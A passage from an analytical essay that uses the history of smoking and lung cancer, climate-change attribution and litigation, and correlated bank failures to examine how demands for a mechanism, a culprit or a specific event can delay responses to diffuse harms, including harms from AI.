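One cigarette adds almost nothing to a person's risk of lung cancer, which usually appears decades after they start smoking, and for most of the twentieth century doctors could not tell from a tumour what had caused it. Researchers had good evidence of the danger by 1950, but a committee advising the US Surgeon General did not conclude that smoking caused lung cancer until 1964, and manufacturers disputed it for much longer. We can use this history to test which demand for concreteness caused the delay.

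### Two studies by Doll and Hill

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Better diagnosis probably explained part of the rise, and the main suspected causes of the rest were polluted air and tobacco. For *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, Doll and Hill (1950) sent interviewers to question patients in twenty London hospitals. They compared 709 patients who had lung cancer with 709 who had other diseases, matching each pair by sex, age group and, where possible, hospital. This is a case-control study, which compares the past of people who already have a disease (the cases) with that of people who don't (the controls).

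Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer (0.3 percent) had never smoked regularly, compared with 27 of the 649 men with other diseases (4.2 percent). Nearly every man in both groups had smoked, but those with lung cancer tended to have smoked more. Among the smokers, 26 percent of the men with lung cancer had smoked the equivalent of 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5 percent of the others.

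The interviewers nearly always knew which patients had cancer, and might have pressed them harder about smoking. Doll and Hill could check for this because 209 patients who the interviewers thought had lung cancer turned out not to have it. These patients' recorded smoking habits resembled those of the other patients without lung cancer.

Doll later told Cancer World that practically no one believed the result except the head of the Medical Research Council and one or two others. He and Hill saw no point in repeating the study, so they tried the opposite design, a cohort study, which records people's habits first and then tracks who falls ill. In October 1951 they sent a questionnaire to Britain's doctors, who were easy to trace, and 34,440 men sent usable replies. They had planned to wait five years, but within two and a half they had recorded 37 deaths from lung cancer, none among non-smokers.

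The study eventually ran for fifty years. *Mortality from cancer in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2005) reported that 16.9 of every 100,000 lifelong non-smokers died of lung cancer each year. The rate was 131 for men who smoked up to 14 cigarettes a day, 234 for those who smoked 15 to 24, and 415 for those who smoked more. Changes in the doctors' own smoking also provided something close to an experiment. *Mortality in relation to smoking* (Doll and Peto, 1976) calculated that their average consumption fell from 9.1 cigarettes a day to 3.6 over twenty years, much faster than among other British men. Lung cancer became relatively less common among the doctors as the study went on, while other cancers did not.

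Doll and Hill had therefore met the demand for measurement almost at once. They had only an outline of the pathway, in which smoke enters the lungs, something in it starts a cancer, and the cancer appears decades later. In 1950 they had no evidence about which part of the smoke was responsible, though they mentioned arsenic from insecticides used on tobacco.

### Fisher's objections and Cornfield's answer

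The most distinguished sceptic was R. A. Fisher, a geneticist who had invented much of modern statistics. Downey (2023), in *Smoking Causes Cancer*, quotes his two alternative explanations: the early stages of a cancer might lead people to smoke, or a person's genes might cause both the smoking and the cancer.

Fisher had some evidence. Identical twins resembled each other in their smoking habits more than other twins did, which suggested that genes influence smoking. Doll and Hill had also reported that 61.6 percent of the smokers with lung cancer said they inhaled, compared with 67.2 percent of the smokers in the matched group, the reverse of what one would expect if smoke caused the disease. The gap vanished when they used all their other patients for comparison, but even then inhaling seemed to make no difference.

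Fisher also feared the effects of a false alarm. In a 1957 letter, which he reprinted in *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (1959), he objected to a call to warn the public through "all the modern devices of publicity". He thought creating "states of frantic alarm" was a worse danger than tobacco.

He was a paid consultant to the tobacco industry, but his arguments still need an answer. He was right that an association does not prove a cause. The usual way to rule out his genetic explanation would be to randomly assign young people to smoke for decades, which would be unethical. Demanding that kind of proof would have protected cigarettes no matter how many people they killed.

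Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues (1959), in *Smoking and lung cancer*, answered with an argument about size. It uses the relative risk (RR), which is the risk among people exposed to something divided by the risk among people who are not. Cigarette smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by *k*. If a share *p*₁ of smokers and a smaller share *p*₀ of non-smokers carry the gene, then

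RR = (1 + *p*₁(*k* − 1)) / (1 + *p*₀(*k* − 1))

However large *k* is, this ratio cannot exceed *p*₁/*p*₀. To produce a relative risk of nine, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If 20 percent of non-smokers carried it, at least 180 percent of smokers would have to carry it, which is impossible. If 5 percent of non-smokers and 90 percent of smokers carried it, the gene would have to multiply the risk of cancer by nearly 19. According to Cornfield and colleagues, nobody had found or even suggested a factor that strong. In a commentary on the paper, Zwahlen gives the relative risk for heavy smokers as about 60, which would require an even stronger factor.

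Lung cancer had also become far more common within a few decades, which counted against a genetic explanation because a population's genes do not change that quickly. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* attributes the rejection of Fisher's theory to this evidence. Researchers also studied identical twins of whom only one smoked and found more lung cancer among the smokers, but not until 1996.

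Schield observed in 1999 that the argument about size had moved the burden of proof onto the critics. Instead of objecting that some unknown factor might be responsible, they had to name one that was strong enough. A demand for concreteness can therefore help someone who warns of a diffuse harm, if it also applies to those who dismiss the warning.

### The Surgeon General's committee and Hill's nine viewpoints

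*Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* describes the very large body of evidence the committee had by 1964. Seven cohort studies gave a combined mortality ratio of 10.8, with individual results from 4.9 to 20.2. Twenty-five case-control studies gave a combined odds ratio of 5.43 (for a rare disease, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk). Two studies by the American Tobacco Company had found no extra deaths among tobacco workers, who smoked heavily. The committee rejected these studies because they compared people healthy enough to hold a job with the whole population and had no record of which workers smoked.

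Some of the waiting in the fourteen years after 1950 was reasonable, because a single case-control study can mislead and a cohort study that did not depend on patients' memories was needed. The later years of waiting are harder to defend, because Cornfield and colleagues had written in 1959 that, although more research was needed, the existing information was "sufficient for planning and activating public health measures".

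Austin Bradford Hill, Doll's partner in both studies, explained how to reach such a judgement in *The Environment and Disease* (Hill, 1965). He proposed nine things to consider before deciding that an association is causal:

- strength, meaning the size of the relative risk
- consistency across different studies, places and methods
- specificity to one disease or one group of people
- whether the supposed cause came first
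- whether more exposure brings more disease
- biological plausibility
- coherence with what is already known about the disease
- experiment, including what happens when people stop
- analogy with known causes

Hill did not think that any of these could prove causation, or that any was indispensable. He wrote that biological plausibility is "a feature I am convinced we cannot demand", because it depends on what biologists know at the time. A nineteenth-century essayist had wrongly given the idea that vermin spread typhus as an example of an absurd association. Hill's own example was a nickel refinery in South Wales. Over ten years, sixteen of about a thousand workers and pensioners died of lung cancer, when only one death was expected, and eleven died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, which is normally very rare. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, but the refinery had changed its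 processes in 1923, and no one who started work after that had developed cancer of the nose.

Hill also thought, as Rudner had argued, that the strength of evidence needed should depend on the consequences of a mistake. Slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, since little harm would follow if the drug turned out to be safe. Hill wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes they enjoyed, but added that this did not mean answering every critic first.

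Tobacco shows that demanding a pathway can delay a warning about a diffuse harm by decades if the demand is for fine detail. An outline of the pathway was available in 1950, which was enough for anyone who asked only for an outline, but someone who insisted on knowing which chemical changed which part of a cell would have waited until the 1990s.

### From a relative risk to one smoker's cancer

Population studies can estimate how many smokers' cancers smoking caused. If non-smokers' risk is 1, smokers' risk is RR, and the part that smoking added is RR − 1. The attributable fraction among the exposed is that added part as a share of the whole:

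(RR − 1) / RR

Lilienfeld, who had worked with Cornfield, reported figures from the American Cancer Society's cohort study in *The Case Against the Cigarette*, an article for *The Nation*. The annual death rate from lung cancer was 12.8 per 100,000 among non-smokers and 127.2 among smokers, which gives a relative risk of about 10 and an attributable fraction among smokers of about 90 percent. If smokers had died of lung cancer at the non-smokers' rate, about 900 of every 1,000 lung cancer deaths among them would not have occurred, but the calculation does not identify which ones.

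The table shows how quickly the evidence weakens as the relative risk falls. The last column shows how strongly a hidden factor would have to be linked to both the exposure and the disease to explain the whole association, assuming the two links are equally strong. It uses a formula from *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios* (Leppälä, 2023) that sharpens Cornfield's argument.

| Relative risk | Attributable fraction | Strength of each link needed |
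|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 2.4 times |
| 2 | 50% | 3.4 times |
| 10 | 90% | 19.5 times |

Public health officials can act on the attributable fraction alone, because it estimates how much disease they could prevent. (Climate scientists apply the same arithmetic to extreme weather.) But in most civil cases, a claimant must show that the defendant more likely than not caused their own injury. If a judge reads that fraction as the probability that smoking caused the claimant's cancer, the claimant passes this test only when the fraction is above 50 percent, which means a relative risk above 2. In 1995 an American appeals court used this cut-off when it required families suing over Bendectin, a morning sickness drug, to show that the drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

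The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins objected to treating the attributable fraction as the probability of causation, because it counts only extra cases and misses people who would have fallen ill anyway but did so sooner because of the exposure. Suppose that 10 in 1,000 unexposed people develop a disease by the age of 70, and 15 in 1,000 exposed people do. The fraction is 33 percent. But we cannot tell from the data whether the exposure also gave the other ten people the disease at 55 instead of 69, in which case it would have harmed all fifteen.

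Another difficulty is that the fraction is an average. For the British doctors who smoked, it was about 93 percent overall, but 87 percent for the lightest smokers and 96 percent for the heaviest. Knowing more about a claimant can therefore raise or lower the estimate, which could change the verdict if the exposure's average relative risk is near 2.

The cut-off also works badly as a rule for companies. A product with a relative risk of 1.9 causes at least 47 percent of the cases among its users, but its maker would owe them nothing. At 2.1, the figure is 52 percent and the maker would have to compensate every user with the disease. A court could avoid this by awarding each claimant a share of the loss equal to the attributable fraction, but the maker would then pay some people its product had not harmed.

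For diffuse harms, the most serious problem is that a small relative risk can account for more deaths than a large one. Hill put smokers' relative risk of death from coronary thrombosis at no more than 2, far below the figure for lung cancer. But heart disease is much more common, and it caused 3,191 deaths among the British doctors in twenty years, compared with 441 from lung cancer. Doll and Peto concluded that smoking killed middle-aged men mainly through heart disease. Rejecting every relative risk below 2 would have meant dismissing the warning about heart disease while accepting the one about lung cancer.

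Hill had made the distinction such a screener needs between two ways of comparing death rates. Their ratio is the better guide to whether one thing causes another, and their absolute difference is the better guide to how many people it kills. The two can point in opposite directions. A weak ratio is a reason to look harder for a hidden factor, but it doesn't mean the harm is small.

### How cigarette companies used demands for proof

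The companies asked for evidence that population studies could not supply. In a 1959 article reproduced in the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Diagnosis* (2022), Clarence Little, scientific director of the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, objected that the American Cancer Society had not allowed for other possible factors, such as personality and previous infections. The article also cites Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Foundation, who complained that no statistical study had "defined the biology of lung cancer".

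Little tried a different argument in *A Brief Review* (1960). Under a heading about cigarettes being blamed for centuries-old diseases, he listed many conditions that statistical studies had linked to smoking, from bladder cancer and emphysema to eye troubles and miscarriages. He implied that a method that links cigarettes to everything cannot be trusted. This was reasonable to test, and the doctors' study later did so. Doll and colleagues found that smokers died of bladder cancer nearly three times as often as non-smokers. But for a group of 13 other cancers, which together killed 638 of the doctors, the annual death rates were almost the same, at 62.6 per 100,000 for current smokers and 65.9 for non-smokers.

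In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in an internal memo that "Doubt is our product". The industry's public statements changed little over the next twenty years. *Cigarette Smoking and Statistical Correlations* (2023) quotes the chairman of R. J. Reynolds, who said in 1981 that the campaign against tobacco rested on "statistical inferences unsupported by clinical findings". By 1990 Philip Morris accepted that smoking was a "risk factor" for lung cancer, but only because "a statistical relationship exists".

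In 1996, Mikhail Denissenko and colleagues published evidence of a detailed mechanism. They studied benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in tobacco smoke that the body converts into a form that binds to DNA. They exposed human cells to that form and found that, within *p53*, a gene that normally helps to prevent tumours, it attached most strongly at the places where lung cancers most often have mutations. This evidence came 46 years after Doll and Hill's first study and did not end the dispute. According to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*, British American Tobacco still maintained in 2003 that science had not established how smoking causes disease.

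The demand for individual proof persisted into the 2000s. Margaret McTear, a Scottish widow, sued Imperial Tobacco over her husband's death from lung cancer. She lost in 2005, when the judge held, among other things, that statistics about a population could not show what had caused one man's disease. On that view, even an attributable fraction above 90 percent would not help a claimant, and neither would further research on populations.

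Many people who asked for a mechanism were sincere. *Medicine and the Public* recounts that the pathologist Ernest Kennaway connected lung cancer with cigarettes before Doll and Hill did, but that his work had little influence because scientists did not yet accept statistical correlation as a legitimate kind of explanation. Laboratory-trained physicians and biologists continued to resist this kind of evidence. The tobacco companies could therefore appeal to a standard of proof that respectable scientists already held.

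This makes it hard to tell an honest demand from a strategic one by its wording. A better test is whether the person making it will say in advance what evidence would be enough. Doll and Hill's critics could reasonably ask for a cohort study in 1950, and a critic who sincerely wanted one would have been satisfied within a few years. Manufacturers also had a reason to demand far stronger evidence than the public would have wanted, because a false alarm about cigarettes would have cost them a great deal of money, while the harm from a missed risk fell on smokers.

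### How closely tobacco resembles diffuse AI harms

Cigarettes had identifiable makers, and in 1999 the US government sued the major ones for misleading consumers about the dangers of smoking. Because the case concerned what the companies had told the public, the government did not have to prove which smokers they had killed. *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*, from Tobacco Control Laws, records that Judge Gladys Kessler found in 2006 that the companies had violated federal racketeering law, and that an appeals court upheld much of her ruling. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* that she imposed only minor sanctions because an earlier appeal had limited what she could order, though she did make the companies publish corrections.

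Tobacco is therefore a poor example of harm without a culprit. In 1950 anyone could have named the companies as responsible, although their fraud came later and few people would yet have blamed them. The demand for a named actor did not cause the delay, and neither did the demand for a specific event, since every death had a date and a certificate. Critics of smoking lacked a detailed mechanism and a way to connect one smoker's cigarettes with that smoker's tumour. Other factors also slowed the response, including addiction and the money that companies and governments made from cigarettes, so even a complete account of the mechanism in 1950 might not have brought quick action.

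The harm was also unusually easy to measure. Death certificates already recorded lung cancer, interviewers could ask people how much they smoked, and researchers could compare smokers with people who had never smoked. The slow loss of people's ability to check AI advice has none of these advantages. No official record counts the errors that a trained clerk would have caught, and if every hospital adopts the same system within a few years, researchers will have no unexposed hospitals to compare with. Doll and Hill faced a similar problem, since only 27 men in their comparison group had never smoked, so they compared heavy smokers with light ones. Researchers could likewise compare hospitals that rely on AI advice to different degrees, if they start collecting data while those differences still exist.

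Most diffuse harms will probably have a small relative risk, like that of heart disease from smoking, rather than a large one, like that of lung cancer. With a relative risk of 10 for lung cancer, Cornfield could dismiss hidden factors almost by arithmetic. Lonely people may be two or three times as likely as others to spend hours with an AI companion, and two or three times as likely to become depressed for other reasons. A hidden factor of that strength could fully explain a relative risk of 1.5 for depression among heavy users, so researchers would need experiments or some idea of the mechanism to rule it out. Asking for a causal pathway is much more reasonable here than it was for cigarettes and lung cancer.

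## Climate change: a known mechanism with no single responsible actor

Climate change is a much better test than tobacco of the demands for a culprit and a datable event. Scientists could describe the mechanism early, but the harm came from billions of people burning fuel over more than a century. For a long time, nobody could tell whether a particular heatwave would have happened without climate change.

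### The mechanism was known by 1979

In 1859 the physicist John Tyndall showed in his laboratory that carbon dioxide and water vapour absorb radiated heat. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by five or six degrees Celsius. He was mainly trying to explain the ice ages. People burned so little coal at the time that he expected a doubling to take thousands of years.

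Charles Keeling began measuring atmospheric carbon dioxide continuously in Hawaii in 1958, and within a few years his measurements showed that it was rising. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, compared the available computer models. It estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would cause between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees Celsius of warming, most probably about 3. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gave the same central estimate in 2021, with a narrower range.

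In 1979, the Charney panel could therefore describe a pathway to anyone who asked, although it could not say what would happen in any particular region. Researchers had only partly met the demand for measurement, because they could measure the cause but not yet distinguish the warming from natural variation. The panel also warned that the oceans might delay the warming by decades, leaving no clear sign of it until a substantial change was inevitable. A government that insisted on seeing an event before acting would have waited until it was too late to prevent substantial change.

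### Sunstein's comparison with terrorism

The United States did little about climate change in the following decades, and after September 11, 2001 it did a great deal about terrorism. Sunstein (2007), in *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change*, pointed out that the Iraq War alone had cost the country more than the expected cost of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that required wealthy countries to limit their emissions. He thought Americans were making a rough cost-benefit calculation, in which they believed fighting terrorism would soon make them safer at an acceptable price, while fighting climate change would cost a lot and bring them little in the near future.

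According to Sunstein, several habits of mind distorted this calculation. People judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example (the availability heuristic), and everyone could recall the attacks of 2001. When an outcome is frightening enough, they pay little attention to how improbable it is, a tendency he called probability neglect. Terrorists also provoke outrage, and people care more about the next few years than about later decades.

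Of these habits, only outrage requires a culprit. Availability requires a memorable event, and the preference for the near future would reduce concern about any slow harm, including one with a single known cause. So even if Sunstein was right on every point, the lack of a perpetrator would explain only part of the difference, and he didn't estimate how much.

*What Shapes Perceptions of Climate Change?* (Weber, 2010) gives more reason to think that the lack of a clear event matters. Climate is an average, and a gradual change in an average is hard to notice amid ordinary variation in the weather. When researchers asked Illinois farmers to recall the temperature and rainfall of the previous seven growing seasons, those who believed the climate was changing remembered a trend, and those who believed it was stable remembered none. Both groups made errors of about the same size. The farmers'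 income depended on the weather, so one can't expect city dwellers to do better.

But Weber also describes people who experienced flooding and did not become more concerned about climate change, perhaps because they saw no connection between the two. An event may therefore draw attention to a diffuse harm only if people know what caused the event.

### Cost, free-riding and lobbying

A government can understand a danger and still have selfish reasons not to act. Suppose a country could spend $10 billion to prevent $30 billion of climate damage worldwide. If a tenth of that damage would have fallen on the country itself, it would be spending $10 billion to save itself $3 billion. Every country would be better off if all of them paid, but each does best when the others pay and it doesn't, which economists call free-riding. Protecting airports is different, because most of the benefit goes to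 the country that pays for it.

A 1997 Senate vote provides direct evidence that American politicians reasoned this way. In July, five months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that set no limits for developing countries. These conditions reflect concerns about cost and free-riding. Senators may have had other reasons for their votes, but the resolution suggests that they had not overlooked the problem.

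Fossil fuel companies also worked to prevent limits on emissions. A plan drafted for the American Petroleum Institute in 1998 defined victory partly as getting average citizens to recognise uncertainties in climate science. This attacked the pathway, the demand climate scientists had met best, and resembled what cigarette makers had done with statistics. Weber herself wrote that many of the reasons for disagreement about climate change are strategic and political.

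Sunstein's comparison cannot separate these explanations. Terrorism and climate change differ in at least five ways: whether they have a perpetrator, how suddenly they strike, what prevention costs, who benefits from it, and which industries stand to lose. With only two cases, any of these differences could explain the result. Sunstein's own account includes cost. He predicted that Americans would support serious measures if they thought the price was low or if a striking incident showed them that they had much to gain soon. The largest climate law Congress has passed, in 2022, relied on subsidies instead of a carbon tax, which fits the first prediction. In 2025, Congress ended many of those subsidies ahead of schedule.

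Most European governments ratified the Kyoto Protocol, although Europeans presumably share the mental habits that Sunstein described. This is limited evidence that psychology alone can't explain American inaction, since some European countries had easier targets because their emissions had already fallen for other reasons.

Depletion of the ozone layer is a closer match. It was gradual, nobody intended it to hurt anyone, and the main harm people feared, extra cases of skin cancer spread over many years, was very diffuse. Governments still agreed in 1987 to restrict the chemicals responsible. Sunstein's newspaper column *Why the apathy on climate change?* attributes the greater public attention to the fear of cancer. But his 2007 article comparing the ozone and climate treaties attributes much of the difference to American self-interest, since protecting the ozone layer was cheap for the United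 States and brought it large benefits. If that is right, a diffuse harm can attract both attention and action when the remedy is affordable.

### Event attribution

For most of this period, a scientist who was asked whether climate change had caused a particular heatwave could say only that warming made heatwaves more likely in general. Event attribution, which researchers developed in the early 2000s, gives a more specific answer. They run climate models many times with the greenhouse gases that people have emitted and many times without them, and count how often each simulated climate produces a heatwave at least as severe as the real one. If *P*₀ is the yearly chance without the emissions and *P*₁ the yearly chance with them, the fraction of attributable risk is

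1 − *P*₀ / *P*₁

Suppose the heatwave occurs 100 times in 10,000 simulated years without human emissions and 400 times in 10,000 with them. The emissions have raised its yearly chance from 1 percent to 4 percent, so the fraction is 1 − 1/4, or 75 percent. Three in four such heatwaves would not have happened without the emissions, but, as with smokers' cancers, we can't tell which ones. The first study of this kind, published in 2004, concluded that human influence had very probably at least doubled the risk of a summer as hot as Europe's in 2003.

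The question "did climate change cause this?" may have two different correct answers, depending on how researchers define the event. One team concluded that natural variation explained most of the 2010 Russian heatwave, while another concluded that the heatwave would probably not have happened without global warming. Friederike Otto and colleagues showed in 2012 that the two conclusions were compatible. Warming had contributed only a small part of the extra heat, but that was enough to make such extreme temperatures about three times as likely.

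Event attribution linked a harm on a specific date to a cause, but that cause was everyone's combined emissions. The physicist Myles Allen had suggested in 2003 that courts could divide liability in proportion to each emitter's contribution. If warming accounts for 75 percent of a heatwave's risk and a company caused 3 percent of the warming, the company would owe 2.25 percent of the damage. Many courts apply a stricter test, called "but for" causation, which requires that the claimant would not have been injured without the defendant's actions.

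### From one company to a loss of income

Callahan and Mankin (2025) set out to meet that stricter test in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*. For each of 111 large fossil fuel producers, they estimated how much richer the world would have been from 1991 to 2020 without the extreme heat caused by that producer's emissions. They counted emissions from both producing and burning the fuel, and calculated the effect in three steps.

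First, they ran a simple climate model more than a thousand times with all the world's emissions, then again with one company's emissions removed. The difference is that company's contribution to global warming. For Chevron it was about 0.025 degrees in 2020, out of more than one degree in total. Next, they used 80 simulations from more detailed models to estimate how the change in global temperature affected the five hottest days of the year in each region. Finally, they estimated the income lost to the extra heat, using the relationship between heat and economic growth in past years. In the tropics, making the five hottest days one degree hotter reduces a region's growth by more than one percentage point, while temperate regions lose much less.

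They estimated that the extreme heat due to all 111 producers cost the world $28 trillion, with a 90 percent range from $12 trillion to $49 trillion. Saudi Aramco accounted for $2.05 trillion, Gazprom for about $2 trillion, ExxonMobil for $1.91 trillion and BP for $1.45 trillion. The table shows Chevron's results for the whole period and for four well-known heatwaves.

| Losses linked to Chevron's emissions | Average estimate | 90 percent range |
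|---|---|---|
| All extreme heat worldwide, 1991–2020 | $1.98 trillion | $0.79 to $3.57 trillion |
| India, 1998 | $1.9 billion | $0.31 to $4.68 billion |
| France, 2003 | $3 billion | $0.05 to $7.05 billion |
| Russia, 2010 | $2.8 billion | a gain of $0.99 billion to a loss of $7.69 billion |
| United States, 2012 | $28.8 billion | $4 to $61 billion |

Chevron almost certainly contributed to the worldwide loss, since even the 99 percent range excludes zero. The figures for single heatwaves are much less certain, and for Russia the company's emissions might have produced a small gain. The four heatwaves together come to $36.5 billion, less than 2 percent of the worldwide figure. Asking for a specific event would therefore produce weaker evidence about a far smaller harm, although people who defend that demand usually expect a dated incident to be more solid evidence.

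The estimates have several weaknesses. The last step, from heat to income, applies an average relationship to every region, and Callahan and Mankin acknowledge that any single region or year will depart from it somewhat. Everett and Tomb (2025), in the opinion article *The Faux Science of Outlawing Fossil Fuels*, object instead that Callahan and Mankin simply accept that industrial emissions cause catastrophic warming. That objection is weaker, because the effect of carbon dioxide on temperature is the oldest and best-tested part of the argument.

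A more basic problem is that Callahan and Mankin remove a company's emissions but hold everything else constant, including the global oil trade. If Chevron had never existed, other companies would have sold some of the same fuel. Had they replaced 80 percent of it, the world would have avoided only about $0.4 trillion of the $1.98 trillion in damage. Thompson's reply to "someone else would have done it" is a good answer to a company that wants to escape blame, but a regulator can't use it to estimate how much damage closing the company would have prevented.

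The figures also depend on choices that climate modeling cannot settle. The loss attributed to a producer responsible for 5 percent of global emissions is $4.2 trillion if emissions are counted from 1850. It falls to $3.3 trillion if the count starts in 1977, when ExxonMobil made its first reported accurate projection of global warming, and to $2.5 trillion if it starts in 1990, when scientists were reaching a consensus. Someone also has to decide whether emissions from a car belong to the company that drilled the oil, the manufacturer or the driver. Callahan and Mankin leave such choices to lawyers, judges and juries. They also leave out the benefits of fossil fuel energy, comparing them to the benefits of a medicine whose maker failed to warn patients about side effects.

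### What courts have accepted

Courts had to deal with partial contributions long before these estimates existed. The table shows four decisions that handled the problem differently.

| Case | What the claimants wanted | Share of world emissions at issue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Massachusetts v. EPA*, United States, 2007 | Federal limits on emissions from new cars | Over 6% (all American transport) | Claimants won |
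| *Kivalina v. ExxonMobil*, United States, 2009 | Money from energy companies to move a village | Never established | Dismissed: harm not traceable to the companies |
| *Urgenda*, Netherlands, 2019 | Deeper cuts in national emissions | About 0.5% | Claimants won |
| *Lliuya v. RWE*, Germany, 2025 | A share of the cost of flood defences | 0.47%, by the original claim | Dismissed: risk to the house too small |

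Kivalina, an Alaskan village of about 400 people, was losing land to storms because sea ice no longer protected its shore. It sued 24 oil, coal and power companies. In 2009 the trial judge dismissed the case, finding "no realistic possibility of tracing" a particular effect of warming to any particular company's emissions. This is a clear example of the demand to identify a specific responsible actor, which the villagers could not have met at the time. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2012, but on the ground that Congress had already given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the job of regulating these emissions.

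Two years before the first Kivalina ruling, the US Supreme Court let Massachusetts challenge the EPA's refusal to limit emissions from cars. The agency argued that new American cars made too little difference to the climate. The majority replied that regulators usually deal with large problems one step at a time, and that a measure that slows a harm is worth having even if it can't reverse it. The Dutch Supreme Court reasoned similarly when it ordered the government, in a case brought by the Urgenda Foundation, to cut emissions by at least 25 percent from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The court held that the Netherlands could not use its small share of emissions as an excuse, because every country could say the same.

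These cases differ from Kivalina mostly in what the claimants asked for. A court can order a government to reduce its own emissions knowing only that they add to the harm, but it usually has to connect a company with one village's losses before making the company pay for them. Demanding a responsible actor makes more sense when someone wants compensation than when they want prevention, and most warnings about AI ask for prevention.

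The German case fell in between. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, lives below a glacial lake that could flood his house. He wanted RWE, a German energy company that has never operated in Peru, to pay about €17,000, or 0.47 percent of the cost of protecting the town. In May 2025 the court in Hamm accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable for its share of a harm on another continent. It dismissed the claim because the court's experts put the chance of a flood reaching the house in the next thirty years at about 1 percent. The judges considered cause and probability separately, as a screener should.

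In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave a non-binding advisory opinion on what countries must do about climate change. The court held that a country can be responsible for its own failure to control emissions even though many others have contributed to the same harm. For compensation, it still required a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the wrongful act and the injury, but said that a link being difficult to establish need not rule out a claim.

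Several courts went further in 2026. In January, a court in The Hague found that the Netherlands had violated the European Convention on Human Rights in a case about Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean (EJIL: Talk!, *Fair Share Obligations in Climate Change Litigation*, 2026). In June, French judges ordered TotalEnergies to account in its climate planning for emissions from the fuel its customers burn (Euronews, *Paris court orders TotalEnergies to account for customers' emissions*, 2026). In October, Australia's High Court overturned the approval of a coal mine's expansion because officials had not properly examined emissions from coal burned overseas (Drugmand, *Australia’s High Court Invalidates Coal Mine Expansion On Climate Grounds*, 2026). In November, Norway's Supreme Court ruled, for much the same reason, that the government had unlawfully approved three oil and gas fields (Drugmand,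 *Norway's Top Court Invalidates Approvals Of Offshore Oil Fields*, 2026).

The Australian and Norwegian judges required officials to count a project's contribution to a diffuse harm before approving it, even though no one had shown which flood or heatwave the fuel would cause. Cases against governments have generally done fairly well. Merner (2026), in *Two High Courts Grapple With Climate Accountability*, a post for the campaigning Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that more than 215 have reached the highest courts since 2015, and that over half ended in favour of climate action.

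Claims for money have done much worse. Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors’ Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025) found that no climate case anywhere had yet led to liability damages. New York tried to avoid lawsuits with a law that would have charged fossil fuel producers $75 billion, but a federal judge struck it down in August 2026, ruling that the state had intruded on a matter of federal interest (The Energy Mix, *Judge Strikes Down New York's Plan to Charge Fossil-Fuel Producers $75B*, 2026). In October, the US Supreme Court heard a related dispute over whether Boulder, Colorado, can sue Suncor and ExxonMobil for climate damage. The ruling could decide the fate of more than two dozen similar claims (Kusnetz, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*, 2026), but the court had apparently not ruled by early December. The main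 obstacle in the United States has therefore moved from establishing who caused the harm to deciding which level of government may deal with it.

### Attention came before attribution

Governments recognised climate change as a danger well before anyone could say who was responsible for a particular loss. In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99 percent sure the warming was not a chance fluctuation. The United Nations set up the IPCC later that year, and in 1992 more than 150 countries signed a treaty meant to prevent dangerous interference with the climate. A known mechanism and measurements of carbon dioxide persuaded them to sign. The first event attribution study came in 2004, and Callahan and Mankin's figures for single companies came in 2025.

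An event may still have helped, since Hansen spoke during a severe drought and heatwave that made his warning easy to report, although nobody could have shown at the time that warming had caused either. Recognition also did not bring enough concern or action. Weber found that climate change usually came last or nearly last in polls that asked Americans about a list of worries, and annual global carbon dioxide emissions have risen by more than half since 1992. But the 1997 Senate vote and the contrast with ozone suggest that cost and free-riding contributed more to this shortfall than the lack of someone to blame.

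Climate change had no clear culprits partly because researchers could not measure each emitter's contribution well, and they have since become better at it. They had two advantages that people who study AI may lack. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whoever emits it, and companies' production records go back a century. Wrong advice from an AI system has no such common unit of harm, since the same error may be harmless in one hospital and fatal in another. Records would be easier to create than a common unit, since hospitals could log which AI advice their staff checked and which they followed without checking.

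## Financial crises: safe banks in an unsafe system

Each tonne of carbon emitted adds a little to the total harm, whoever releases it, but the risks that banks take don't combine so simply. A purchase that makes one bank safer can also make many banks more likely to fail at once, so a supervisor who checks every bank carefully may still miss the danger. A few economists described this problem years before the 2008 crisis, so we can ask whether others ignored them because their warnings were too vague.

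### Two banks that share their risks

Suppose two banks each own a different risky asset. Each asset has a 6 percent chance of losing 60 and a 4 percent chance of losing 120, and otherwise loses nothing. The losses are independent, and a bank fails if it loses more than 50. Each bank then sells half of its asset to the other, so both hold half of each.

After the swap, a bank fails if the two assets together lose more than 100. This happens if at least one asset loses 120, which has a probability of 1 − 0.96², or 7.84 percent. It also happens if both lose 60, which adds 0.36 percentage points.

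| | One asset each | Half of both |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a particular bank fails | 10% | 8.2% |
| Chance that at least one bank fails | 19% | 8.2% |
| Chance that both fail together | 1% | 8.2% |
| Average total loss on the assets | 16.8 | 16.8 |

A supervisor who examines either bank on its own correctly concludes that it has become safer. But the two banks now hold the same assets and always fail together, so the chance of losing both has risen from 1 percent to 8.2 percent.

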